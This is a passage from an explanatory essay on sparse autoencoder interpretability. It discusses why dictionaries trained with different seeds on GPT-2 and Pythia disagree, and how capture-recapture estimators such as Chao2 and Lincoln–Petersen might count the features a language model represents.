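The opposite error arises when two runs represent the same part of the activations with different latents. Similarly, two surveyors could each divide the same park into ten plots, but draw the boundaries so differently that none of their plots match. This mismatch would not be evidence that the park contains many more plots that neither has found.

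Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that this happens. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same range of directions in each dictionary. Axes fitted to the unstable latents of one dictionary described those of another almost equally well. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked nearly as well on a dictionary from a different seed.

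The region that the unstable latents share is still large, equivalent to about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. It could contain many real features as well as arbitrary divisions, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent is arbitrary.

One test of the mechanism used artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly each time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the runs recovered similar subspaces.

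Separately trained dictionaries can also disagree because they have too many latents. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The dictionaries' average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, different runs could learn different acceptable latents for the same feature. The disagreement was not a sign of undiscovered features, since there were none left.

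In GPT-2, the unstable latents are probably not mainly rare features that most runs' dictionaries were too small to include. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens fires 1.8 million times in a billion training tokens, so a shortage of examples can't explain why other runs lack it. However, the average may hide some much rarer latents.

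Gerasimov and colleagues also removed randomly chosen latents from a dictionary, taking four unstable ones for every stable one to compensate for the difference in how often they fire. Removing the unstable latents had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Typical examples were words containing "wr" or "Tro".

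Some unmatched latents may still stand for real features that other runs missed. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model predicted where the latent fired with 87% accuracy, but the latent's counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A good description is weak evidence, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, some latents still got high scores for their descriptions, but few of these latents recurred in other runs.

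### A pool that keeps growing

If runs divide the same region differently, successive runs can keep adding "new" kinds almost indefinitely. In a plane, at most seven directions can all have similarities below 0.7 to one another, but in 450 dimensions the limit is astronomically large.

Paulo and Belrose's two main figures for Pythia fit a simple model in which about 33,000 repeatable kinds of latent each have a 65% chance of appearing in a run, and every run adds about 11,500 latents that never recur. Nine runs would then produce about 136,000 different kinds and 100 runs about 1.2 million, including the same 33,000 repeatable ones. The measured share of unmatched latents was still falling slowly as more dictionaries were added, so 11,500 is probably too high. But Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline much better than one that falls to zero, so some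 latents might never recur, however many runs are done.

Gerasimov and colleagues built such a pool for GPT-2. They added each latent from their dictionaries to a list only if its similarity to every latent already on it was below 0.7. They then made new dictionaries from different parts of the list and trained each briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

A dictionary built from the 16,384 kinds that recurred most often reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. In one such selection, every kind had at least roughly a 30% chance of reappearing. Choosing the 16,384 that recurred least often gave a worse result than starting from random directions. So the list contains at least one dictionary's worth of fairly repeatable kinds, but the part that keeps growing seems to add little useful.

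The errors from unequal chances and from arbitrary divisions do not cancel, because they affect estimates of different quantities. If most of the unmatched latents in Pythia are arbitrary divisions, 78,000 is too high for the number of features that training on this text can find. It could still be far too low for N, since features below the inclusion threshold affect neither the matches nor the mismatches. The evidence from GPT-2 suggests that arbitrary divisions explain much of the disagreement between seeds, but it contains no information about how many features all 96 runs missed.

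### Chao2 across training runs

With more than two dictionaries, a researcher can use Chao2, which tolerates unequal chances, and treat each dictionary as one sampling unit.

For Pythia, the number found in exactly one of nine is about 103,000. Paulo and Belrose do not report how many were in exactly two, but the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of a dictionary's latents found in exactly one other | Kinds found in exactly two dictionaries | Unseen kinds according to Chao2 |
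|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,400 | 642,000 |
| 10% | 14,700 | 321,000 |
| 20% | 29,500 | 161,000 |

If 42% is the average overlap between all pairs, the share in the first column is at most about 26%, so Chao2 would estimate at least 122,000 unseen kinds. In the simple model with 33,000 repeatable kinds, only about 345 kinds would appear in exactly two dictionaries, so Chao2 would estimate nearly 14 million unseen kinds, even though no repeatable ones remain unseen.

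Chao2's lower bound on the number of features can therefore be too high here, because latents that never recur inflate the count of singletons, as misread DNA sequences do.

Paulo and Belrose have published their trained dictionaries, so anyone could work out the missing figure. Doing so would first require sorting the latents of all nine dictionaries into kinds. Pairwise matching does not do this, because a latent in dictionary A can match one in B, which matches one in C, while the latents in A and C are at right angles. Nine dictionaries are also fewer than the 20 sampling units that Colling recommends for Chao2. Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 dictionaries would be enough, and would show whether the estimate levels off or keeps growing with the number of runs. Link's warning about unequal chances of capture would still apply.

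Training on different text would address the shared threshold better than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five selections of text, some of which overlapped. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of latents matched, which corresponds to Lincoln–Petersen totals between about 28,000 and 63,000. But when a feature is common in one collection because the collection specialises in it, finding it there makes finding it in the other less likely. The two dictionaries then share fewer features than independent samples would, which raises the estimate.

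Artificial data would let researchers measure these errors. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known features, so a researcher could train 20 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it with different seeds and compare the estimates with the true number. If every run found the same common features, both estimators would return roughly 4,096. If the runs disagreed, the researcher could check whether the unmatched latents represented additional features or different mixtures of the same ones.
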